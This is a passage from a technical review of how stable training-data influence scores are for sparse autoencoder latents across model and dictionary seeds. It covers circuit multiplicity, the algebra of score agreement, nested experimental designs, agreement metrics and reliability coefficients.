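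Another approach is to translate several models' activations into a common space and train a single SAE there, so that the models share one set of latents. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) did this and compared the texts that activated each latent most strongly in different models. Among 590 candidate latents, the median Jaccard index between these sets of texts was 0.57. Sharing an SAE avoids having to match latents between models, but the translation is also trained, so a new run could change it. And because the SAE was trained on the common space, some of the agreement may come from the translation rather than the models.

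*PolyPythias* (2025) lets researchers study seeds at a small scale without pretraining their own models. It added 45 training runs to the Pythia family, for a total of ten seeds at each of five sizes. The seed changes both the initial weights and the data order. Performance on standard tests, internal representations and the course of training were largely stable across seeds, with a few outlier runs. This stability is reassuring for targets defined by behaviour, but models can perform equally well with different neurons, as the small share of universal neurons suggests.

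Functional tests work even if no individual activations match. For instance, an analyst can find the induction heads in a retrained Pythia model by their induction scores. But two heads can pass the same test and still compute the result differently. Small networks trained to combine elements of a mathematical group, such as the rotations of a square, show a similar difference. According to the review in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), these networks consistently implemented the same general algorithm, but their learned representations varied with the seed.

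### Several circuits for one function

The target can also be a circuit, a set of connections between components that together perform a task. The results may then differ even if the model and any dictionary stay the same. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched a single GPT-2 model for circuits that identify the indirect object of a sentence. For example, after "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", the model should predict "Mary".

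Their search keeps as few connections as possible, sets all others to zero, and requires the remaining ones to perform the task alone. After finding one circuit, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, and both performed the task perfectly. They shared 96 connections, about twice as many as expected by chance. Even without the penalty, 20 searches that differed only in their random starting point found 6,560 different connections, of which only 20 appeared in every search.

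Chen, Jin and colleagues conclude that the model contains many mechanisms for the same task, all active in normal use. But some of the circuits may be able to do the task while contributing little to it in the intact model, as one of their own tests suggests. They identified three connections that formed a tiny circuit with 87% accuracy. Removing any one of the three from the full model made almost no difference, but removing any two reduced accuracy from 100% to about 31%, although every other connection remained active. If the model had many independent mechanisms for this task, the others should have made up for the loss.

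The search objective also affects how much the circuits vary. With Edge Pruning, another search method, the least similar pair of circuits overlapped by 6% when the objective was to get the task right, and by 34% when it was to reproduce the full model's predictions over its whole vocabulary. An analyst who attributes a circuit to training documents would therefore need to fix the objective and repeat the search from several random starting points, even for a single trained model.

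## How the two sources of variation combine

No published study seems to have derived how changes in the language model and changes in the latent jointly affect an influence score. The algebra below is an illustration based on the ordinary influence formula, and any numbers without a cited source are invented.

### The score as a dot product

Start with the frozen-direction question, which asks how training documents move the activation of an existing latent. The latent has encoder direction $w$ and bias $b$, and the target $f$ is its mean activation over $n$ test tokens. Let $S$ be the set of test tokens on which the latent is active, and $x_t(\theta)$ the language model's activation at token $t$. Then

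$$f(\theta) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{t \in S} \big( w \cdot x_t(\theta) + b \big).$$

Treat $S$ as fixed. The bias doesn't depend on $\theta$, so it drops out of the gradient, which is $\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t \in S} J_t^\top w$, where $J_t$ is the matrix of derivatives of $x_t$ with respect to $\theta$. Putting this into the influence formula gives

$$I(z) = w \cdot v(z), \qquad v(z) = -\frac{1}{n} \sum_{t \in S} J_t\, H^{-1} \nabla_\theta L(z).$$

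The vector $v(z)$ is the predicted shift in the model's activations per unit of extra weight on document $z$, summed over the active tokens and divided by $n$. For a single test input, this is the score Kowal and colleagues compute for a concept vector.

The direction $w$ comes from the SAE. Almost everything in $v(z)$ comes from the language model, but the latent determines which tokens are in $S$. A new dictionary run therefore changes $w$ and $S$ but does not change the derivatives, the curvature or the documents' gradients. A new model seed changes all of these, as well as the activation space in which $w$ and $v(z)$ are vectors.

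### A new dictionary run on the same model

Suppose document A shifts the activations by $(1, 0)$ and document B shifts them by $(0, 1)$. For a latent with direction $(1, 0)$, A scores 1 and B scores 0. The latent's counterpart in another dictionary run has direction $(0.70, 0.714)$. The cosine between the two directions is 0.70, so the pair passes the usual threshold, but A scores 0.70 and B scores 0.714 on the counterpart, so B ranks first instead of A.

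A closer match makes such reversals rarer, but they can still happen. If the shifts are $(1, 0)$ and $(0.9, 0.5)$, the first latent's scores are 1 and 0.9. A counterpart at cosine 0.95, with direction $(0.95, 0.312)$, has scores of 0.95 and 1.01, which reverses the order.

For a whole corpus, let $\Sigma$ be the covariance matrix of the shifts $v(z)$ across documents. If two matched latents have directions $w_1$ and $w_2$ and are active on the same tokens, the correlation between their scores is

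$$\rho = \frac{w_1^\top \Sigma\, w_2}{\sqrt{(w_1^\top \Sigma\, w_1)(w_2^\top \Sigma\, w_2)}}.$$

If the shifts have the same variance in every direction, $\Sigma$ is a multiple of the identity matrix and $\rho$ is the cosine between $w_1$ and $w_2$. Two latents matched at cosine 0.7 then share 49% of the variance in their scores. If the distribution of shifts is also rotationally symmetric, the chance that two random documents swap order is the angle between the latents divided by 180°, which is about 25% at cosine 0.7 and 10% at cosine 0.95.

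The top of the list is more sensitive to the distribution of the scores. With a million documents, a correlation of 0.7 and normally distributed scores, two top-ten lists would share fewer than one document on average. But influence scores may not be normally distributed. Chen and colleagues found that the scores for induction heads follow a power law, with the top tenth of positively scored samples contributing up to half of the total. If scores for latents have similarly heavy tails, the two lists would share four or five documents, because a few documents with very large shifts would rank near the top for both latents.

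Equal spread is a convenient assumption, and real shifts are unlikely to satisfy it. Let $p$ be the variance of the shifts along $w_1 + w_2$, the direction that the two latents share, and $q$ the variance along $w_1 - w_2$, the direction in which they differ. If the shifts along these two directions are uncorrelated and the latents have cosine $c$,

$$\rho = \frac{(1+c)\,p - (1-c)\,q}{(1+c)\,p + (1-c)\,q}.$$

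At $c = 0.7$, the correlation rises to 0.96 if $p$ is nine times $q$, and falls to −0.23 if $q$ is nine times $p$.

The scores may agree better or worse than the cosine suggests. An encoder direction can change a lot along dimensions where the activations hardly vary, because this barely affects the reconstruction. If documents don't shift the activations much along those dimensions either, the scores will agree better than the cosine suggests. But two dictionary runs might also divide LaTeX text differently, one by command and the other by the kind of formula. LaTeX documents probably shift the activations mostly within the region that represents LaTeX, where the two latents differ, so the scores could agree worse. The cosine is therefore only a first guess at how well the scores will agree.

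The relevant cosine is also the one between the encoders, and a decoder match at 0.7 doesn't guarantee any particular value for it.

If the set $S$ of active tokens differs between the two latents, their shifts $v_1(z)$ and $v_2(z)$ are sums over different tokens. Suppose each component of $v_1(z)$ has correlation $\kappa$ with the same component of $v_2(z)$ across documents, different components are uncorrelated, and all components have equal spread. The scores then have correlation $c\kappa$. If $c = 0.7$ and $\kappa = 0.9$, the correlation is 0.63, so the two sets of scores share about 40% of their variance.

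*Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* shows how much the active tokens matter, though it doesn't measure influence scores. The experiments used the image models DINOv2 and SigLIP in three settings, with five SAEs in each. In every setting, 640 sampled latents and their matches in the other four SAEs gave 2,560 pairs. A pair passes if the change in the model's output from removing the latent differs from the change from removing its match by at most half the size of the first change, which means a squared error of at most 0.25. In the three settings, 12%, 41% and 70% of pairs passed.

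The same error can be computed directly at the SAE's layer, without running the rest of the model. It is

$$1 + r^2 - 2\,r\,c\,a,$$

where $c$ is now the decoder cosine, $a$ is the cosine between the two latents' activations across tokens, and $r$ is the ratio of their overall strengths. If the latents are equally strong, the error is at most 0.25 only when $ca$ is at least 0.875. A pair at decoder cosine 0.7 would fail this version of the test even if both latents had identical activations on every token.

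On new images, a rule based only on $a$ wrongly predicted the output test for 41 to 57 of the 2,560 pairs, while a rule based on the decoder and encoder cosines was wrong for 56 to 81. Where and how strongly two latents activate therefore predicts the test's outcome at least as well as their directions do. The output test is stricter than comparing document rankings in one respect, because doubling a latent's strength doubles all its influence scores without changing their order.

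### A new model seed

A retrained model has its own latent $w'$ and its own shifts $v'(z)$. These vectors cannot be compared directly with those of the original model, but the score $w' \cdot v'(z)$ can, because it is a single number.

If the second model were a rotated copy of the first, with rotation $Q$, then $w' = Qw$ and $v'(z) = Qv(z)$, and every score would stay the same as long as both vectors came from the same model. The scores could be wrong if an analyst used the old latent to score documents in the new model. For example, a 90° rotation turns the shifts of documents A and B into $(0, 1)$ and $(-1, 0)$, so the old latent $(1, 0)$ would give them scores of 0 and −1 instead of 1 and 0.

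Retrained models aren't exact rotations of each other. Suppose that after the best possible alignment of their activation spaces, two matched latents have an encoder cosine of $c$, and each component of the documents' shifts has a correlation of $\kappa$ between the models. Under equal spread, the correlation between the scores is again $c\kappa$, but $\kappa$ now covers every way retraining changes the model's response to a document, including different gradients, different curvature and a different stage of development at the chosen checkpoint. If $c = 0.7$ and $\kappa = 0.5$, the correlation is 0.35, and the two sets of scores share about 12% of their variance.

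Nobody seems to have measured $\kappa$ for a pretrained language model, but results from Kowal and colleagues hint at the relative importance of the two vectors. Their three scores that use the same concept vector treat gradients and curvature very differently. These scores nearly always correlated more strongly with each other than the two gradient-free ones did with ordinary influence functions, which use a different target. The choice of direction may therefore determine much of the ranking even if the rest of the calculation changes. However, each comparison used a single fine-tuned model, and replacing $v(z)$ with an approximation that takes less compute may not resemble replacing it with the shifts from another seed.

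### What adds and what multiplies

Let $s_{md}(z)$ be the score of document $z$ for a latent found in dictionary run $d$ on the model trained with seed $m$. Assume for now that the latent has a counterpart in every run. The score splits into three parts:

$$s_{md}(z) = \mu(z) + \alpha_m(z) + \beta_{md}(z).$$

The first part, $\mu(z)$, is the average over all model seeds and dictionary runs. The second is the difference between the average for model $m$ and that overall average, and the third is the variation specific to one dictionary run. The third part averages to zero within any one model, so it is uncorrelated with the other two. If the first two parts are also uncorrelated with each other, the variance of the scores is the sum of the variances of the three parts.

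Suppose the variances are 4, 3 and 3. Two dictionary runs on the same model share $\mu$ and $\alpha_m$, so their scores have a correlation of $7/10 = 0.7$. Two complete reruns share only $\mu$, so their scores have a correlation of $4/10 = 0.4$. Anyone who retrains only the SAE will therefore overestimate how closely the scores would agree between complete reruns. Estimating the three variances requires several models and several dictionary runs on each.

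This addition applies only to latents that have a counterpart. To find out how many published findings would reappear, an analyst has to multiply. Take a finding to be one entry on a list, such as "document 5 is among the ten most influential for this latent". It reappears if the latent has a match in the new run and the document is also on the match's list, so

$$P(\text{finding reappears}) = P(\text{match}) \times P(\text{document listed} \mid \text{match}).$$

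Suppose that 42% of latents have a match in the new run, and that half the documents on a latent's list also appear on its match's list. Then $0.42 \times 0.5 = 0.21$, or about a fifth, of the findings would reappear. With the 30% match rate that Paulo and Belrose found for Llama 3 8B, the share would be 0.15. Both calculations assume that only the dictionary is retrained. Retraining the model with a new seed would probably lower both the match rate and the overlap between lists.

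In this example, agreement is 0.5 among matched latents and 0.21 across all findings. Both figures are correct, but a reader who sees only the first could easily conclude that half of all findings are reproducible.

### Why the two sources may depend on each other

The product is exact only if the second factor comes from matched latents. Taking it from elsewhere, such as the average agreement over all targets, gives the wrong result if latents that reappear also have unusually steady scores. Suppose half of the latents have a match rate of 0.9 and an agreement of 0.7, and the other half have 0.1 and 0.3. Multiplying the two averages gives $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$, but the correct share is the average of $0.9 \times 0.7$ and $0.1 \times 0.3$, which is 0.33. If the two agreement values were swapped, the correct share would be 0.17.

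The ablation tests on image models suggest that reproducibility is concentrated in certain latents. At layer 6 of DINOv2, where 12% of pairs passed, 50 of the 640 sampled latents passed with their matches in all four of the other SAEs. If each pair had an independent 12% chance of passing, the expected number would be less than one. For SigLIP, 211 latents passed with all four, compared with about 19 expected. The latents that passed everywhere were almost exactly those with the highest cosines, so latents with closely matched directions also tend to have reproducible effects, at least for this kind of effect.

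Influence scores may follow the same pattern, for two reasons. In the GPT-2 SAEs that Gerasimov and colleagues trained, stable latents are active more than twice as often as unstable ones. A stable latent's mean activation therefore draws on more test tokens, so chance differences in wording should affect its gradient less. Stable latents also matter more for next-token prediction, which may give training documents a more consistent effect on them.

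But some latents that rarely reappear across runs could still have stable lists of influential documents. A latent that responds only to words containing "cran" has few candidates for its most influential documents, so if another run contains a match, the same few may well top its list. Nobody has measured how a latent's probability of reappearing relates to the stability of its influence scores, so the direction of the relationship is a guess.

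### Refitting the dictionary to the changed model

The score $w \cdot v(z)$ holds the latent fixed while a document changes the language model. In the refitting question, retraining the SAE on the changed model then changes the latent too.

Let $\phi^*(\theta)$ be the SAE weights that minimise the SAE's loss $L_{\text{SAE}}(\phi, \theta)$ on the activations of a model with weights $\theta$. The target is now $F(\theta) = f(\theta, \phi^*(\theta))$, and $\theta$ affects it in two ways, directly and through the SAE. The implicit function theorem gives the second effect. At the minimum, the gradient with respect to $\phi$ is zero, and it has to stay zero as $\theta$ changes:

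$$\nabla_\phi L_{\text{SAE}}(\phi^*(\theta), \theta) = 0.$$

Differentiating with respect to $\theta$ gives

$$H_\phi\, \frac{d\phi^*}{d\theta} + C = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{d\phi^*}{d\theta} = -H_\phi^{-1} C,$$

where $H_\phi$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the SAE's loss with respect to its own weights. The entries of $C$ are the mixed derivatives, which describe how the loss gradient for each SAE weight changes with each weight of the language model. By the chain rule, the influence score becomes

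$$I_{\text{refit}}(z) = -\big( \nabla_\theta f - C^\top H_\phi^{-1} \nabla_\phi f \big)^\top H^{-1} \nabla_\theta L(z).$$

The first term in brackets gives the frozen-direction score. The second is the refitting term.

An analyst can compute the refitting term without forming the whole matrix $C$, which has a column for every weight of the language model. They would solve $H_\phi u = \nabla_\phi f$ for a vector $u$, take the dot product of $u$ with the SAE's loss gradient, and differentiate the result with respect to $\theta$. Solving for $u$ is the hard part, because it requires an inverse curvature matrix for the SAE on top of the one already needed for the language model.

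The refitting term becomes large if several sets of directions reconstruct the activations almost equally well. The loss is then nearly flat along any path from one set to another, so $H_\phi$ has very small entries along that path and its inverse has very large ones. For example, suppose a dictionary has a single latent and no sparsity rule, and the activations have only two dimensions. The best direction is the one along which the activations vary most.

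Let the activations have variance $g + 1$ along the first axis and 1 along the second, so that $g$ is the gap between them. The best direction is the first axis. Now suppose that a small change to the language model introduces a covariance $\epsilon$ between the two dimensions. The best direction rotates by an angle $\omega$ that satisfies

$$\tan 2\omega = \frac{2\epsilon}{g}.$$

For small changes this is approximately $\omega \approx \epsilon / g$, which is what the implicit function theorem predicts. With $\epsilon = 0.01$, the results are:

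| Gap between the variances | Actual rotation | Rotation predicted by the derivative |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6° | 0.6° |
| 0.1 | 5.7° | 5.7° |
| 0.01 | 32° | 57° |
| 0.001 | 44° | 573° |

The same change to the model barely rotates the direction when the gap is large but rotates it by more than 30° when the gap is small. At a gap of zero, every direction is equally good and the derivative doesn't exist. The last two rows show that the formula fails where the refitting term matters most. Adding damping to $H_\phi$ would keep the prediction bounded, but the result would depend on how much damping the analyst chose.

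The flat directions of the SAE's loss matter only if the target changes along them. Rotating a latent within a well-defined subspace changes its activation, so a target based on that single latent can change along a flat direction. This could well happen in the GPT-2 subspaces that Gerasimov and colleagues found to be reproducible even though the individual directions in them were not.

The derivative also covers only part of the effect of retraining an SAE. It describes how one solution shifts as the model changes, as it might if training continued from the old SAE weights. A new SAE seed can lead to a different solution with different latents, which no derivative taken at the first solution can predict. A refitting score for one dictionary run is therefore still specific to that run.

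### Smoothness and the TopK rule

The formula requires conditions similar to those for ordinary influence functions. For the language model, Chen and colleagues assume that the loss is twice differentiable and strictly convex near the optimum. The refitting term likewise requires that the SAE's loss is smooth near $\phi^*$, that training has reached a point where the gradient is zero, and that $H_\phi$ has an inverse. The target must also be differentiable in both sets of weights.

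SAEs violate some of these conditions even without TopK. In a ReLU SAE trained on reconstruction alone, doubling a latent's encoder direction and bias while halving its decoder direction leaves the reconstruction unchanged, so $H_\phi$ has no inverse. But the latent's activation doubles, so the target changes along this flat direction. Lim and colleagues and Gerasimov and colleagues avoid this problem by keeping the decoder directions at unit length. A latent that never activates causes a similar problem, because small changes to its weights do not affect the reconstruction.

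TopK adds a more serious difficulty. When a ReLU latent becomes active on a new token, its activation rises gradually from zero. A TopK latent that enters the top $K$ can go straight from zero to a large value, while the latent it displaces drops to zero. The reconstruction loss for that token jumps as well. The usual gradient ignores these jumps because it treats the current selection of latents as fixed.

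This also affects the simple score $w \cdot v(z)$. Suppose a latent is active on 1,000 test tokens and a change to the model raises its activation by 0.001 on each, for a total of 1. If the same change brings the latent into the top $K$ on one more token, with an activation of 1.5, the true total is 2.5, but the formula with a fixed set $S$ predicts only 1. Averaging over many tokens turns the jumps into a steady trend, but the gradient still omits it. TopK training therefore tends to settle where this incomplete gradient averages to zero, which need not be a minimum of the actual loss.

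Training departs even further from the theorem's assumptions because of how it handles inactive latents. Lim et al. and Gerasimov et al. add an auxiliary loss that trains these latents to reconstruct what the active ones miss. Gerasimov et al. apply it to latents inactive for more than 20 consecutive batches. Whether a latent receives this extra training depends on the recent history of the run, so the final weights don't minimise any single fixed function. An analyst could still compute a refitting term for a TopK SAE, but would have to check its predictions against retrained SAEs.

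### The missing experiment

No study seems to have varied the model seed and the dictionary run together and measured attribution. The closest published check is by Chen and colleagues, who compared top rankings across random seeds. They describe this as a test of incidental randomness in their pipeline but don't specify which random choices they varied. The check also concerns induction heads, which need no dictionary.

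A small version of the experiment looks feasible. Training three dictionaries on each of the ten existing *PolyPythias* seeds of one size would require 30 SAEs and no pretraining. The documents' gradients depend only on the language model, so one pass over the documents per model would be enough to score the latents from all three of its dictionaries. Matching latents across the ten models would be harder.

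## How to measure agreement between runs

To find out how much a latent's influence scores depend on the seeds, an analyst has to repeat the training and compare the results. The comparison involves choices of its own, such as how to match latents and which measure to use, and these can make the same runs look similar or very different. A full comparison could go as follows:

1. Fix the training corpus, the settings for both kinds of training, the attribution method and a pool of documents to score.
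2. Train $S$ language models, each with its own seed.
3. Train $R$ dictionaries on each model, again with a new seed every time.
4. Choose the target latents in one dictionary run, the anchor, before computing any influence scores.
5. Look for each target's counterpart in every other run.
6. Compute the influence of every document in the pool on each target and its counterparts.
7. Compare the scores between dictionaries on the same model and, separately, between dictionaries on different models.

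With five models and five dictionaries trained on each, there are 25 runs and 300 pairs of runs. In 50 of these pairs, both dictionaries were trained on the same model.

### Dictionaries nested within models

Each dictionary run belongs to one model. The third dictionary on model A and the third on model B may have the same SAE seed, but they learn from activations in different spaces, so they correspond no more closely than any other pair across the two models. Statisticians call this a nested design, as with pupils in schools, where pupil 3 in one school has no special connection to pupil 3 in another.

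Treating the 25 nested runs as independent makes the average score look more precise than it is. Suppose a document's score varies between models with a variance of 1, and between dictionaries on the same model with a variance of 0.5. If the runs were independent, the average score would have a variance of $1.5/25 = 0.06$. The correct variance is $1/5 + 0.5/25 = 0.22$, because all five dictionaries on a model share that model's effect on the score.

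The 300 pairs aren't independent either, since each run appears in 24 of them. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility*, which studies how similar SAE decoders are across seeds, treats its pairwise statistics as dependent. One way to get error bars for a nested design is to resample whole models, each with all of its dictionaries, and measure how much the result varies. Five models give only a rough estimate, but resampling individual pairs would make the result look far more certain than it is.

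### Matching on one text and scoring on another

Cosine matching requires no text, but it works only between dictionaries on the same model. *Features of SAEs are universal*, an informal post, tried SAEs across nine separately trained Pythia-70M models and found that they failed catastrophically at reconstructing another model's activations. According to its full title, the features are the same up to an unknown random rotation. If so, an analyst could estimate the rotation from both models' activations on the same text and then compare directions. Alternatively, the analyst could correlate the latents' activations directly, which also requires text.

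The text used to match latents between runs should be separate from the text that defines the attribution target. Suppose an analyst uses 100 tokens to compare a latent with 16,384 unrelated candidates. If activations were normally distributed, the best candidate would typically have a correlation of nearly 0.4 by chance. With 10,000 tokens this falls to about 0.04, but most latents are active on very few tokens, so the effective sample is much smaller than the token count.

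Suppose two latents are paired because they happened to be active on the same tokens. If the target is then each latent's mean activation on those tokens, their influence scores will agree better than they would on new text, because the tokens where the latents are active determine the gradients of both targets. Matching on one set of passages and scoring on another avoids this. Neither set should overlap with the SAE's training text, a precaution Gerasimov and colleagues took when they measured how often latents activate.

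Two latents that match the same anchor latent also may not match each other. At the usual cosine threshold of 0.7, they can be about 91° apart, or nearly perpendicular. An analyst who wants to compare all 25 runs should match each pair of runs directly, or at least report the cosines between the anchor latent's counterparts.

Similar directions don't guarantee similar behaviour, so it makes sense to test matches by function too. Gerasimov and colleagues describe an anonymous 2026 submission, *Benchmarking cross-seed feature correspondence in sparse autoencoders*, that compares several ways of matching latents between seeds. It evaluates them with ablation effects, like the experiments on image models, and with substitution tests, which replace a latent with its counterpart and check whether the model still behaves the same way.

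The methods in that benchmark include optimal transport, which can match one latent to several latents in the other run. This suits attribution because an influence score is linear in its target. If one run has a single LaTeX latent and another has separate latents for commands and equations, the score for a weighted sum of those two latents is the same weighted sum of their scores.

### Comparing two rankings

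The most common measure of agreement is Spearman's rank correlation over the whole document pool. If document $i$ moves by $d_i$ places between two rankings of $n$ documents, then

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}$$

when there are no ties. A value of 1 means the rankings are identical, and unrelated rankings average 0.

Rank correlation is a poor measure of agreement at the top of the list. If the ten most influential documents in a pool of a million swap places with the ten least influential, the correlation falls only from 1 to 0.9999, although the published top ten is now completely wrong. Most documents have scores near zero, and their order dominates the result even though it is unimportant.

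The Jaccard index of two top-$k$ lists measures what readers of such lists actually see. It is easy to misread, however, because two lists of equal length that share half their documents have an index of only 1/3. The level expected by chance also depends on the length of the lists. For two random lists of $k$ documents from a pool of $N$, it is approximately

$$J_0 \approx \frac{k}{2N - k}.$$

For the top ten of a million documents, $J_0$ is about 0.000005. For the top 10% of a pool of any size, it is about 0.05. An index of 0.06 would therefore be far above $J_0$ in the first case but barely above it in the second.

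The index ignores the order within each list and treats a document that drops from place 10 to place 11 like one that drops to last place. Reporting the index for several values of $k$ helps with this. The index also counts near-duplicates as different documents, so if one run lists a web page and the other lists a copy of it, the two don't count toward the overlap. Removing duplicates from the pool beforehand helps with that.

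Rank correlation and the Jaccard index compare two runs, while the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean, describes one document's scores across many runs. The coefficient becomes very large when the mean is close to zero, and it is sensitive to differences in scale between runs. If every score in the second run is exactly twice the score in the first, because the matched latent activates twice as strongly, each document has a coefficient of about 0.47 even though the two rankings are identical.

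Dividing all the scores in a run by their standard deviation removes this problem. Subtracting their mean as well would move the zero point, so documents that support the target could appear to oppose it. In a nested design, an analyst should also compute the coefficient separately across dictionaries for the same model and across models, because a single figure mixes the two sources of variation.

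### Checking the scores against retraining

A method can do well on these measures by being consistent, even if its scores are wrong. For example, ranking documents by length would give perfect agreement across all seeds. The linear datamodeling score (LDS) instead compares an attribution method's predictions with the results of retraining.

To compute it, a researcher draws random subsets of the training data, usually half of it each time. For a subset $A$, the method predicts the target by adding up the scores of the documents in it:

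$$G(A) = \sum_{z \in A} I(z, f).$$

The researcher then trains models on each subset and measures the target in each model. Let $F(A)$ be the average of this measurement over all possible seeds. The LDS is the rank correlation between $G(A)$ and $F(A)$ across subsets, averaged over the targets.

In practice, nobody knows $F(A)$, because researchers can train only a few models on each subset. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse, 2026) separates the resulting training noise, which is the variation in the retrained models' outputs, from method noise. Method noise is the variation in the attribution scores, which depend on the model that produced them and on any sampling inside the method.

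Training noise makes good methods look worse than they are. Let $\nu$ be the variance of the noise in one retraining divided by the variance of $F(A)$ across subsets. If the researcher averages $r$ retrainings per subset, the ordinary (Pearson) correlation becomes

$$\rho_r = \frac{\rho}{\sqrt{1 + \nu / r}},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation without training noise. Drawing more subsets doesn't remove this bias. Vary and colleagues estimated $\nu$ for an image classifier trained from scratch and for two language models, BERT and GPT-2, fine-tuned from fixed checkpoints. The median over test examples was 3.43, 0.19 and 0.39. The next table shows what these values would do to a method whose true correlation is 0.50.

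| Task | $\nu$ | 1 retraining per subset | 5 retrainings | 20 retrainings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification (CIFAR-10) | 3.43 | 0.24 | 0.39 | 0.46 |
| Language modelling (GPT-2) | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Question answering (BERT) | 0.19 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.50 |

The low values for the language models are encouraging, but each model started from the same pretrained weights in every run. Pretraining with a new seed could produce much more noise.

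Vary and colleagues found a way to correct for training noise with as few as two retrainings per subset. The researcher estimates the noise variance from the differences between retrainings, then subtracts the noise's contribution from the variance of the averaged outputs. With this correction, their bound on the error shrinks with the square root of the number of retrainings, rather than the cube root as with plain averaging, so halving the bound takes about four times as many retrainings instead of eight. In the experiments, two retrainings per subset could reproduce the standard five-retraining score with one-half to one-fifth as many retrainings in total.

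Method noise has the same effect on the correlation. Averaging the scores from $E$ independent attribution runs divides the variance of this noise by $E$, so we can forecast how much a larger ensemble would help. On the image and question-answering tasks, forecasts from two attribution runs (five for the noisiest method) came within 0.008 of the measured score.

Using few subsets biases the estimated rank correlation downward. With ten subsets and a true rank correlation of 0.50, the usual estimate averages about 0.46 if the data are normally distributed. Averaging over thousands of test examples doesn't remove this bias, because it is similar for every example. With a correction for the bias, estimates from 32 subsets were as accurate as uncorrected estimates from 96.

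Vary and colleagues note that training noise is correlated across test examples because a single retrained model supplies the output for all of them. The noise is correlated across latents for the same reason. If an analyst scores 10,000 latents on five models, the latents on each model share one model seed, so the study has only five independent observations of how the model seed affects scores.

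The LDS has a further problem for an SAE latent, because the researcher has to measure the target in every retrained model and some of these models may have no counterpart for the latent. Dropping those models biases the score towards training subsets that preserve the latent, which may be the least informative ones. If all the models are fine-tuned from the same checkpoint and fine-tuning doesn't change the activation space too much, the researcher can use the same direction for the latent in every model and avoid matching.

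The LDS also tests only the average output, so it would miss the images that Mlodozeniec and colleagues found in MNIST, whose removal mainly changes how much the predictions vary between seeds. And it requires a lot of training. The main experiments used 12,000 networks for the image classifier (300 subsets with 40 retrainings each) and 8,000 fine-tuning runs for GPT-2. Even with the corrections, four subsets with two retrainings each would mean pretraining a language model eight times.

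### The reliability coefficient

For most latents, then, agreement between runs will be the only evidence available. We can summarise this agreement using the earlier split of each score into a shared part $\mu(z)$, a model part $\alpha_m(z)$ and a dictionary part $\beta_{md}(z)$, with variances $\sigma_\mu^2$, $\sigma_\alpha^2$ and $\sigma_\beta^2$.

An analyst can estimate all three variances from covariances across documents, after rescaling the scores in each run to mean 0 and variance 1. The average covariance between runs on different models estimates $\sigma_\mu^2$, and the average covariance between dictionaries on the same model estimates $\sigma_\mu^2 + \sigma_\alpha^2$. The variance within a run is the sum of all three. For example, if the correlations are 0.8 within models and 0.4 between them, the three variances are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2.

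If the analyst averages the scores over $S$ models with $R$ dictionaries each, the reliability coefficient is

$$\text{Rel}(S, R) = \frac{\sigma_\mu^2}{\sigma_\mu^2 + \sigma_\alpha^2 / S + \sigma_\beta^2 / (SR)}.$$

It is the share of the variance in the averaged scores that would persist if somebody repeated everything with new seeds. It is also the correlation to expect between the analyst's averaged scores and those of a colleague who uses the same design. With variances of 1, 1 and 0.5, which are assumed for illustration, the results are:

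| Models | Dictionaries on each | SAEs in total | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 0.48 |
| 5 | 1 | 5 | 0.77 |
| 5 | 5 | 25 | 0.82 |

Training four more dictionaries on the same model barely improves reliability. Even an unlimited number would only raise it to 0.50, because averaging over dictionaries does not reduce the variation that comes from the model. Training one dictionary on each of five models instead raises it to 0.77. Ten models with one dictionary each would reach 0.87, more than the five-by-five design achieves with 25 dictionaries.

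For a fixed number of SAEs, using more models never lowers reliability, because each new model also brings a new dictionary. But the gain may be too small to justify the compute. With variances of 1, 0.1 and 1.4, one run again has a reliability of 0.40, but five dictionaries on one model reach 0.72, close to the 0.77 from five models with one dictionary each. A small pilot study could show which case applies.

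The best split also depends on the compute needed. Let $C_m$ be the compute for each additional model, including the documents' gradients, and $C_d$ the compute for each additional dictionary. For a fixed budget, the reliability is highest at about

$$R = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_\beta^2}{\sigma_\alpha^2} \cdot \frac{C_m}{C_d}}.$$

With the variances from the table and a model that takes 100 times as much compute as a dictionary, this gives about seven dictionaries per model. If the models already exist, as the *PolyPythias* models do, $C_m$ covers only the gradients. If the gradients take twice as much compute as training a dictionary, one dictionary per model is best. At least some models still need a second dictionary so that the analyst can separate $\sigma_\alpha^2$ from $\sigma_\beta^2$.

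All of this assumes that the claim is about training on the corpus in general. If an auditor wants to explain one released model, $\alpha_m(z)$ is part of the answer and moves to the top of the fraction:

$$\frac{\sigma_\mu^2 + \sigma_\alpha^2}{\sigma_\mu^2 + \sigma_\alpha^2 + \sigma_\beta^2 / R}.$$

With the same variances, this is 0.80 for one dictionary and 0.95 for five, so the auditor should use the compute for more dictionaries and does not need a second model.

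### Targets without a match

A reliability coefficient needs scores from several runs, so it can only describe latents with counterparts in other runs. Requiring more runs excludes more latents. In the five-by-five design, a complete set of scores requires a match in all 24 other runs. Suppose a latent has a 95% chance of a match in each run, the minimum for Gerasimov and colleagues to call it stable. If the runs are independent, it has a complete set with probability $0.95^{24}$, or about 29%. Analysing only complete sets would exclude most latents that just qualify as stable, and a larger share of less stable ones. It is better to estimate the covariances from every available pair and to report how many pairs each estimate uses.

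Analysts can also increase the apparent agreement by making the matching rule stricter. For example, at a cosine threshold of 0.7, 60% of latents might have a match, and the top-ten lists of matched latents might overlap by 50% on average. At 0.9, only 25% might have a match, but with an average overlap of 80%. The stricter threshold raises the overlap among matched latents but lowers the share of all listed documents that reappear from 30% to 20%.

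A study should therefore report both the share of targets with a match and the agreement among those targets, preferably at several thresholds. Gerasimov and colleagues varied the threshold for the matching step and found that raising it lowered the share of stable latents for every type of SAE they tested, but didn't change which types were more stable. They also repeated the main analysis with five different anchors, because the latents in any single anchor run depend partly on chance.

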